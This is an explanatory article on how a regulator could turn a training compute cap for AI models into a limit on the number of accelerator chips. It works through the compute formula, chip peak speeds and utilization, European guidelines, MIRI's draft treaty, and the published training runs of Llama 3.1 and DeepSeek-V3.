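# Converting a training compute cap into a limit on the number of AI chips

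## What is a training compute cap, and why enforce it by counting chips?

A training compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Supporters argue for caps because models have tended to grow more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, as developers have used more arithmetic to train them. A regulator cannot watch the operations, so proposals for a cap focus on the specialised chips that perform them, which a regulator can find and count. But a chip limit restricts how fast a developer can compute, not the total computing that goes into one model, so whether it can enforce a cap depends on how long the chips run.

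### Operations, chips and clusters

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A current AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on data, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeats this many times. The model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used over the whole run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3 followed by 24 zeros.

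Speed has a separate unit, floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the compute spent on a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. News stories often write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, and many readers miss the difference.

Developers train large models on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic that AI requires. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers at its peak. Scher and colleagues use it as a unit of measure, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. A single H100 at peak speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, so developers connect many accelerators into a cluster that works on one job. Scher and colleagues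 propose treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines together carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to share work.

There is less agreement on what counts towards training compute than on the unit. Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, and continues with post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds no agreed standard and reports that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act counts the compute used for everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Two developers could therefore honestly report different totals for the same model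 because they used different definitions.

### Caps and thresholds in December 2026

Nearly all the FLOP figures written into law are thresholds, which don't prohibit anything. Once a model's training compute passes the threshold, the law presumes that the model may be dangerous and places extra requirements on its developer. Under the AI Act, the developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack, but may still train and sell it.

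A training compute cap bans any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty with such a cap for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The treaty also sets a lower threshold, above which a run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause. The treaty bans runs above the cap unless that body grants an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

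The American debate has been about where to set a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. California's governor vetoed one state bill, SB 1047, but a later one, SB 53, became law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backed SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic has since circulated its own federal bill, which would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported in October. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), calls it an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.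 The bill's harshest provision would let the government ask a federal judge to halt the release or use of a model that poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, but it would not stop anyone from training such a model.

| Rule | Line, in FLOP | Above the line | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk assessment, evaluation, incident reports, security | In force | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* |
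| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force | IT之家 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Testing, outside evaluation, incident reports | Draft, not enacted | 24/7 Wall St.; Baker Botts |
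| MIRI draft treaty, lower line | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring | Proposal | Scher and colleagues |
| MIRI draft treaty, upper line | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | Ban | Proposal | Scher and colleagues |

No government appears to have adopted a training cap or a chip limit by early December 2026. The bill in the US Congress that comes closest to a cap, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is based on capabilities rather than training compute. It would ban systems that can match or exceed human cognition across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. An earlier bill text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office would limit hardware through a moratorium on building new AI data centres, but it would not restrict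 training on existing clusters.

The most recent proposal for a cap came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November he suggested that laboratories agree on a shared limit to pretraining loss until they can monitor and understand their models well enough, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so laboratories would agree not to push it below the limit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward after pretraining) can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In his example, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149), so a loss cap would have stopped the weaker model first.

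A similar objection applies to FLOP, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. Defenders of the measure reply that compute still matters and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. They would keep it but add other measures. McCandlish wants a lower threshold and attention to what models can do, while Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms alongside the cap.

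### Why count chips

If a training cap is written in FLOP, developers and inspectors know in advance which runs are illegal. They can't know this under a ban on capabilities because, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out, nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. By then, containing it may be impossible.

It does not tell the inspector how to notice one. Someone with access to the machines and their records can work out how many operations a run took, but an outsider sees almost nothing. In the dispute over Anthropic's bill, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the 10^25 line and put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Four days later, McCandlish gave a figure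 for most Claude models that was less than a tenth of that. Both statements may be true, since the largest models could have used more compute than the rest, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But these are some of the most closely watched products in the world, and outsiders were still guessing at their training compute until the company commented.

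Large numbers of chips are much harder to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling are counted. Such a cluster needs a power connection, permits and a building at least the size of a football field. Few companies can make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced processes, and TSMC depends on lithography machines made by a single Dutch company, ASML. A regulator can in principle track accelerators from the factory to the data centre and know how many a developer holds before any training run begins.

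The other inputs to AI, data and algorithms, can't be controlled this way because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the copies work as well as the originals. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. An accelerator, by contrast, can run only one user's computation at a time, and whoever holds it can refuse to let others use it.

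Counting chips is not enough to enforce the cap, because finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues therefore split the world's accelerators into two groups. Under their draft treaty, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must move within 120 days into facilities declared to the treaty's technical body, where inspectors check what the chips are used for and can hold a training run to its permitted total of compute. Smaller clusters may stay outside these facilities without monitoring. The chip limit is the boundary between the two groups, and it has to substitute for the compute cap only outside the declared facilities.

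The case for counting chips is weakest when the limit is as low as sixteen, because the power draw, buildings and permits that make chips easy to see come with clusters of thousands. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many small companies could afford, and they fit in two server cabinets. MIRI concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Sastry and colleagues recommend that controls on compute exclude small-scale AI hardware, chiefly to protect privacy.

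### A rate and a total

Suppose a government wants to prevent car journeys of more than 1,000 kilometres. It cannot read odometers, so it fits every car with a device that limits its speed to 50 kilometres an hour. A car at that speed travels 1,000 kilometres in 20 hours and can keep going. The device enforces the distance rule only if something else, such as fatigue or an empty tank, reliably ends the journey within 20 hours.

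A chip limit restricts the rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s, whereas a training compute cap restricts the total number of operations, measured in FLOP. A thousand accelerators running for one day perform as many operations as one accelerator of the same type running equally hard for a thousand days. Halving a cluster therefore doubles the time it needs to reach the cap but does not otherwise limit the total. To convert the cap into a number of chips, a regulator has to assume a maximum length for a training run. If runs can last twice as long, the permitted cluster must be half the size.

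The need to assume a training time is easy to overlook. Sastry and colleagues, who distinguish carefully between measuring hardware and measuring the compute that went into a model, write that a cluster's specifications allow one to determine whether it can train a system with given compute requirements. This is true only if one has already decided how long the training may take. Scher and colleagues state the link between computing speed and training time more explicitly. They write that a limit on unmonitored operations per second would make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow".

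MIRI leaves to judgement how slow a training run must be to count as infeasible. It says 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and that a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected. The treaty text does not limit how long a small cluster may run. Its article on chips does forbid owners of small clusters from networking them into larger ones, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for prohibited training.

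## How does a number of chips become an amount of training compute?

Four quantities determine the training compute of a run: how many chips the developer uses, how fast each chip can calculate, what share of that speed the run achieves, and how long the run lasts. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and look up their speed. The achieved share and the length of the run depend on how the developer uses the chips, and the conversion requires a value for each.

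### The formula

Training compute is the product of the four quantities:

C = N × P × U × T

- C is training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- P is the peak throughput of one chip, in FLOP/s.
- U is utilization, the share of the peak that the run achieves, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- T is run length, in seconds.

The units agree on both sides. N × P is the cluster's peak speed in FLOP/s. Multiplying by U lowers that speed without changing the unit, and multiplying by T cancels the "per second", so the result is in FLOP. T has to be in seconds, and a day has 86,400 of them. In practice, U is always below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

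An H100 working on 8-bit numbers has a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. At 50% utilization, 1,000 H100s perform 1,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP per day, so they reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, after about 117 days.

The formula can be rearranged to give the run length or the number of chips:

T = C / (N × P × U)

N = C / (P × U × T)

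If C is a training cap and N is a chip limit, the equation for T gives the implied run length, the time a cluster at the limit needs to reach the cap. Halving the number of chips doubles the time, so 500 H100s would need 234 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with 117 days for 1,000. To use the equation for N, the regulator has to assume a run length T.

For a given type of chip and a given utilization, training compute depends only on the product of N and T. Engineers and cloud companies therefore often measure a run in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark used chip-hours to estimate the cost of reaching the European and American thresholds. Assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, he calculated that 10^25 FLOP takes 3.47 million H100 chip-hours, or $6.9 million at $2 an hour. (He then multiplied by 1.5 to allow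 for bugs and cluster problems.) At that hourly rate, the cost is the same whether the developer rents 10,000 chips for two weeks or 1,000 chips for nearly five months.

A cluster can also change size during a run. In the example above, reaching 10^25 takes 117,000 chip-days. If the developer loses half of the 1,000 chips after 60 days, 57,000 chip-days remain, and the other 500 chips need another 114 days to finish. A developer can also save the model, stop for a month and continue from the same point. The pause does not reset the total, and T counts only the time the chips spend on the run.

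### The formula in European guidelines

The European Commission (2025) uses the same product in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that have to work out whether a model passes one of the thresholds linked to the AI Act. An annex sets out what the Commission calls the "hardware-based approach":

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units used or expected to be used". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator.) L is "the total duration of use" in seconds, H is the "peak theoretical performance" in FLOP per second, and U is the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". The formula is the same as the one above, but with different letters.

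Under the annex, a provider with several types of chip takes a weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical format, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much toward the threshold as a 16-bit one, even though the chip performs it in about half the time.

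In one of its worked examples, the Commission estimates the training compute of an unnamed language model from its published documentation, which gives 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilization of 50%, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The example doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the run, but the calculation needs only their product. A thousand chips could have done the work in 15 days, or a hundred in 154.

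Providers may use any method that is accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the figure they report. This is a fairly generous margin. *Estimation*, the methods page for the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of AI models, puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30–50%. If a provider knew everything except utilization and assumed 40%, the true figure would differ from the reported one by at most 25% anywhere in that range. An error in C causes the same percentage error on the other side of the equation, so an error of up to 30% either way turns the 117 days in the example into anything from 82 to 152.

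The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission intends to follow them when enforcing the Act, according to its accompanying page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026.

The formula gives all the operations that a cluster performs, but a legal definition of training compute may leave some of them out, which matters more for a cap than for a reporting threshold. The European Commission lets providers exclude safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, and calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory. But compute used to generate private training data counts, even for samples the developer discards. An inspector who multiplies chips by hours will tend to get a higher figure than the developer's legal total, and needs the developer's records to explain the difference.

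### Counting operations from the model's design

A developer can also calculate training compute without knowing anything about the chips. For most language models the rule is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which developers split text before training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model processes a token to make a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model's layers to calculate how to reduce the error. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute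 as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6.

Training compute depends as much on the number of training tokens as on the number of parameters. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, over six times as many, but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little more than half as much compute. If a developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens count each time.

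The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. This computation grows with the length of the passage but is small for large models processing passages of ordinary length. For mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them, Epoch AI counts only the parameters that are active for a given token.

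Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because an estimate from hardware usually requires an assumption about utilization. Its example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developers reported using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, an older accelerator with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50%, the top of Epoch's typical range, it would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty requires approval for runs above its lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so whether a run like this one needed approval would depend only on the assumed utilization.

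Unlike Epoch, a regulator of unmonitored clusters has to rely on the hardware formula, even though utilization is uncertain, because only the developer knows how many parameters and tokens went into an undeclared run.

### Two documented runs

Meta and DeepSeek have published enough detail to compare the methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes the training of DeepSeek-V3. Both models are now old, but developers rarely publish chip counts for newer ones.

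| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | 405 billion | 37 billion (of 671 billion) |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips | Up to 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
| Achieved speed per chip | 380–430 trillion FLOP/s (reported) | 343 trillion FLOP/s (calculated) |
| Chip-hours of pre-training | About 26 million (calculated) | 2.66 million (reported) |
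| Length of pre-training | At least 67 days (calculated) | 54 days (from reported chip-hours) |

Meta reports that pre-training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure calculated from the number of parameters and tokens. On 16,384 H100s, each chip achieved about 400 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 41% of the peak, so the cluster ran at about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing the total compute by that speed gives 67 days. The real run must have taken longer, because Meta did part of the training on 8,192 chips and had to restart after hardware failures.

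The 54 days mentioned in the paper are the period over which Meta logged interruptions, not the length of the run. Putting 54 days into the formula gives 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth less than the reported total.

The Llama figures also show that the rule that halving the chips doubles the training time is only approximate. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, the speed of each chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s because each group of chips had a smaller batch of data to work on at a time. Doubling the chips therefore made the cluster only 1.86 times as fast, so halving the 16,384 chips would have made the run 1.86 times as long. Smaller clusters tend to waste less time on communication, so a chip limit slows a developer slightly less than the rule predicts.

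DeepSeek reports the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, but not the utilization. Pre-training took 2.664 million H800 chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Extending the amount of text the model can handle at once and then post-training it brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, excluding earlier research and experiments. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed in these formats but slower connections between chips.

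Pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated from parameters and tokens. Using all 671 billion parameters instead of the active 37 billion would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too much. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 by the chip-hours, converted into seconds, gives an average of 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit.

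An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and the 8-bit format, and who assumed the 50% utilization used in the Commission's examples, would have calculated 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly three times the count from the model's design and just short of the European threshold. The whole error would have come from the assumed utilization.

Neither run is a fully independent test of the formula. Utilization is defined as the ratio of what the chips achieved to what they could have achieved, so the two sides of the equation must agree when U has its true value. Meta's figure is a "model FLOPs utilization", which engineers calculate by counting the operations the model requires, much as the rule of 6 does. For DeepSeek-V3, U comes from dividing one estimate by the other. The runs do confirm that the published numbers of chips, hours, parameters and tokens are consistent with each other and that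 the achieved speeds are plausible, but a regulator can't determine from them what utilization the next developer will reach.

### How long clusters of different sizes take

The table below gives the time that clusters of H100s need to reach each total, at 8-bit and 50% utilization.

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 hours | 11.7 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
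| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.7 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.7 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.7 days |

The same times recur along the diagonals because ten times as many chips perform ten times as many operations in the same period. For a total between two columns, the time scales in proportion. At these settings, 1,000 chips take 11.7 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take them about 38 days.

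At these settings each chip runs at one H100-equivalent, the speed used for MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 chips. That is about two and a half times the speed Meta's chips achieved and nearly three times the speed of DeepSeek's. At Meta's 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 1,000 H100s would need 289 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, rather than the 117 days needed at one H100-equivalent. A regulator may still prefer to assume the faster speed, because a chip limit based on a slower developer's speed would let a more efficient developer reach the cap early.

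In the table, a hundred thousand H100s pass 10^24, the cap in MIRI's treaty, in less than three hours. A hundred H100s take 117 days, about twice as long as DeepSeek spent on pre-training. Those hundred chips would need 32 years to reach 10^26, so a chip limit would work as a cap on its own there, since nobody would wait that long for a model.

### From a cap to a number of chips

To set a chip limit, the regulator solves the formula for N. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and the regulator believes no unmonitored run will last longer than 180 days. The other settings are the same as in the table.

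1. Convert the run length into seconds: 180 × 86,400 = 1.56 × 10^7.
2. Work out what one chip can do in that time: 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 1.56 × 10^7 = 1.54 × 10^22 FLOP.
3. Divide the cap by this amount: 10^25 / (1.54 × 10^22) ≈ 650 chips.

Before rounding, the answer is 649.8, so a limit of 649 chips would keep a 180-day run just below the cap. The table gives the same rounded result in fewer steps. If 1,000 chips take 117 days, a cluster that takes 180 days must have 1,000 × 117/180 = 650 chips.

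If the regulator had assumed that runs last at most 90 days, the limit would have been 1,300 chips. With a maximum of 360 days, it would have been 325. If the regulator sets the limit at 650 chips and a developer runs that many for 360 days, the training run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the cap, without exceeding the chip limit. The assumed speed affects the limit about as much. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved, the same cap and 180 days would allow about 1,600 chips.

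## Which figures for chip speed and utilization should the conversion use?

For a cap of 10^25 FLOP and runs of up to 180 days, the formula gave a limit of 649 H100s at one assumed speed and about 1,600 at another. Speed is peak throughput times utilization (P × U), but manufacturers publish several peaks for the same chip, and engineers calculate utilization in more than one way. Two regulators using the same formula in good faith could therefore set limits that differ by a factor of five.

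### Why one chip has several peak speeds

The FP16 format stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can fetch them from memory faster and multiply them with simpler circuits, so it performs more operations per second. Training adds up many tiny adjustments, which rounding errors can spoil, so developers mix formats. For example, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most, but not all, of the heavy arithmetic in training DeepSeek-V3.

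Nvidia's product page for the H100 SXM lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8, twice the peaks used in the earlier calculations. In a datasheet that rounds these figures, Nvidia (2024) explains that they assume sparsity and that the speeds are half as high without it. Sparsity means that half the values in one of the matrices are zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Epoch AI considers the sparse figures relevant only to running a finished model, so a calculation about training should start from the dense figures, which assume no skipping.

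The table compares the H100 with Rubin, a newer chip that Nvidia has in full production. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Format | H100, as listed (sparse) | H100, dense | Rubin, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 989 | 495 | 2,000 |
| FP16 | 1,979 | 990 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | Not listed | Not listed | 35,000 |

The H100's page is easy to misread. It gives 989 as the TF32 speed with sparsity. The dense FP16 speed is also 989, but the page doesn't list it.

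Halving the advertised figure doesn't give the dense figure for every chip. Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity, but the dense figure is 35,000 trillion. An inspector who halved the advertised figure would get 25,000 trillion and allow 40% too many chips.

The choice of number format also matters more on newer chips. Switching from FP16 to FP8 doubles an H100's speed but more than quadruples a Rubin's, and switching to FP4 doubles the Rubin's speed again. A regulator who assumed FP16 would underestimate the top speed of an H100 by a factor of two and that of a Rubin by a factor of almost nine.

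After a training run, an analyst can try to find out which number format the developer used, but that information may not be available. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that took one V100 a week to train. Its developers did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's special matrix circuits, so the estimate of its training compute could be off by a factor of four. A regulator who sets a chip limit has even less information, because the limit has to cover runs that have not started.

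### What utilization measures

Chips fall short of their peak speed partly because they wait for data, and Epoch AI notes that memory speeds have improved more slowly than processing speeds. In a cluster, some of the work also doesn't divide evenly among the chips.

Two measures of the shortfall are common. Model FLOPs utilization counts only the six or so operations per parameter per token that the model requires. Hardware FLOPs utilization counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats. The two differ because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A model utilization of 41%, Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, would then correspond to a hardware utilization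 of about 55%.

The choice between model and hardware utilization depends on what the cap counts. The European Commission lets providers leave out calculations repeated to save memory, so model utilization fits its definition. Scher and colleagues define FLOP as the number of mathematical operations performed, which on a literal reading includes the repeats. At Meta's speed, 1,000 H100s would need 289 days to perform 10^25 FLOP of model operations. If they also repeated every forward pass while performing model operations at the same rate, they would reach 10^25 total operations after 217 days. A regulator who applied model utilization to a cap on total operations would then overestimate the time needed to reach the cap by a third.

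Monitoring software often uses "GPU utilization" to mean the share of time the chip was doing anything at all. A chip can be busy 100% of the time and still run at 40% of its peak speed, so this figure doesn't belong in the formula.

The published values cover a wide range:

| Run or source | Utilization |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (reported in 2021) | 25% |
| GShard (reported in 2021) | 39% |
| Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, large language models | 43–52% |
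| LaMDA, a Google language model | 56.5% |
| GSPMD, a Google method for dividing work among chips | Up to 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 38–43% of the FP16 peak |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), calculated | 35% of the FP16 peak, 17% of the FP8 peak |

The first five values are from Epoch AI's older guide to estimating training compute. They come from different chips and methods, so the order shows no clear trend. The guide also reports 30–75% utilization in Epoch AI's own single-chip experiments and describes anything above 75% as very unlikely. According to the guide, smaller models should do better than large ones, especially if they fit in one chip's memory. Most of the figures for large clusters may therefore be too low for the small clusters that a chip limit would leave unmonitored.

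The table gives two utilization percentages for DeepSeek-V3 because utilization depends on the peak speed it is measured against. Against the sparse FP8 peak that Nvidia advertises for the H100, the same run's utilization is only 9%. All three percentages describe the same actual speed, and each gives the right training compute when used with its matching peak. Using 35% with the dense FP8 peak would double the estimate, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

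For the same reason, DeepSeek's 17% utilization doesn't show that its engineers did worse than Meta's, who reached 41%. DeepSeek's chips achieved only about 14% fewer operations per second than Meta's, even though they had slower connections to one another. Comparing achieved FLOP/s avoids the confusion.

### How much the choice matters

The next table again uses the cluster of 1,000 H100s and a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The third column gives the time the cluster needs to reach the cap. The last column gives the largest number of H100s that would stay below the cap in a 180-day run.

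| Assumption | Speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Time for 1,000 H100s | Limit for 180-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 100% utilization | 1,979 | 58 days | 324 chips |
| FP8, 50% | 990 | 117 days | 649 chips |
| FP16, 50% | 495 | 234 days | 1,299 chips |
| FP16, 40% | 396 | 292 days | 1,624 chips |

The cluster and the cap are the same in every row. The top row is a theoretical bound, since no real run reaches 100% utilization. The bottom row is close to what Meta achieved. A regulator who mistook the sparse FP8 figure for the dense one and assumed 50% utilization would also get 58 days, because the sparse figure doubles the assumed chip speed and 50% utilization halves it.

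If the regulator picked the bottom row because it describes a typical run, the limit would be 1,624 chips. A developer who trained on that many chips in FP8 at 50% utilization would reach the cap after 72 days. By day 180, the run would have used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the cap, and nobody would notice because a cluster of legal size would not be monitored.

For the limit to hold, the regulator must assume the highest plausible chip speed and utilization, not the average. Average figures come from a mix of skilled and careless developers. When Epoch AI asked a few PhD students how they optimized their training runs, most said they didn't. A developer trying to reach the cap with a restricted number of chips has a strong incentive to optimize.

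Scher and colleagues assume FP8 at 50% utilization and call this "realistic but optimistic", meaning optimistic about what the developer can achieve. The evidence for the H100 supports that description, since the assumed speed is more than twice the best that Meta reached, but it isn't an upper bound. At 62% utilization, the highest value in the older figures for clusters, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 94 days instead of 117. At 75% they would need 78 days, and the limit for 180-day runs would fall from 649 chips to 433. A regulator who wants a firm guarantee would use the limit of 433, though no published large run has come near 75% utilization in FP8.

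This caution restricts lawful users. With 649 chips, a developer who works in FP16 at 40% utilization can perform only 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 180 days, less than half of what the cap allows. With 1,624 chips, the same run would take 72 days. The limit also applies to people who never train models and only run existing ones or simulate the weather. Under the MIRI draft, they could still use a larger cluster if they placed it in a declared facility, which would mean accepting inspection and perhaps moving their chips. A separate chip limit with no such facilities would restrict them more.

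### H100-equivalents and Total Processing Performance

Scher and colleagues, who measure all chips in H100-equivalents, define the unit as 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, "or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840". They calculate TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, without sparsity. Each of these operations is two FLOP, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the dense peak in trillions of FLOP/s. For an H100 in FP16, TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. (The draft also gives 15,840 as the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of FLOP/s. The two quantities are different, and the numbers agree only because the draft's limit is 16 chips and FP16 has 16 bits.)

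Multiplying by the bit length should stop a chip from looking more powerful merely because its maker quotes the speed in a shorter format. This works for the H100, which is twice as fast in FP8 as in a 16-bit format but uses half as many bits per number. Its TPP in FP8 is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the same as in the 16-bit format apart from rounding.

American export controls already use total processing performance (TPP). Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as Nvidia's H200 does.

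Rubin breaks the symmetry between formats:

- FP4: 35,000 × 4 = 140,000
- FP8: 17,500 × 8 = 140,000
- FP16: 4,000 × 16 = 64,000

Rubin's TPP is still the same at FP4 and FP8, but it is less than half as high at FP16 because Nvidia has increased the speed of shorter formats far more than that of FP16. One Rubin therefore counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents if the inspector uses FP16 and as 8.8 with FP8 or FP4.

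The two halves of the draft's definition mean the same thing for the H100 but not for Rubin. Under the draft's cluster limit, an owner could keep three unmonitored Rubins under the FP16 reading but only one under the other. The draft bases the limit on the sum of the chips' TPP without saying which format to use. Adding that the highest TPP in any supported format counts would close this gap.

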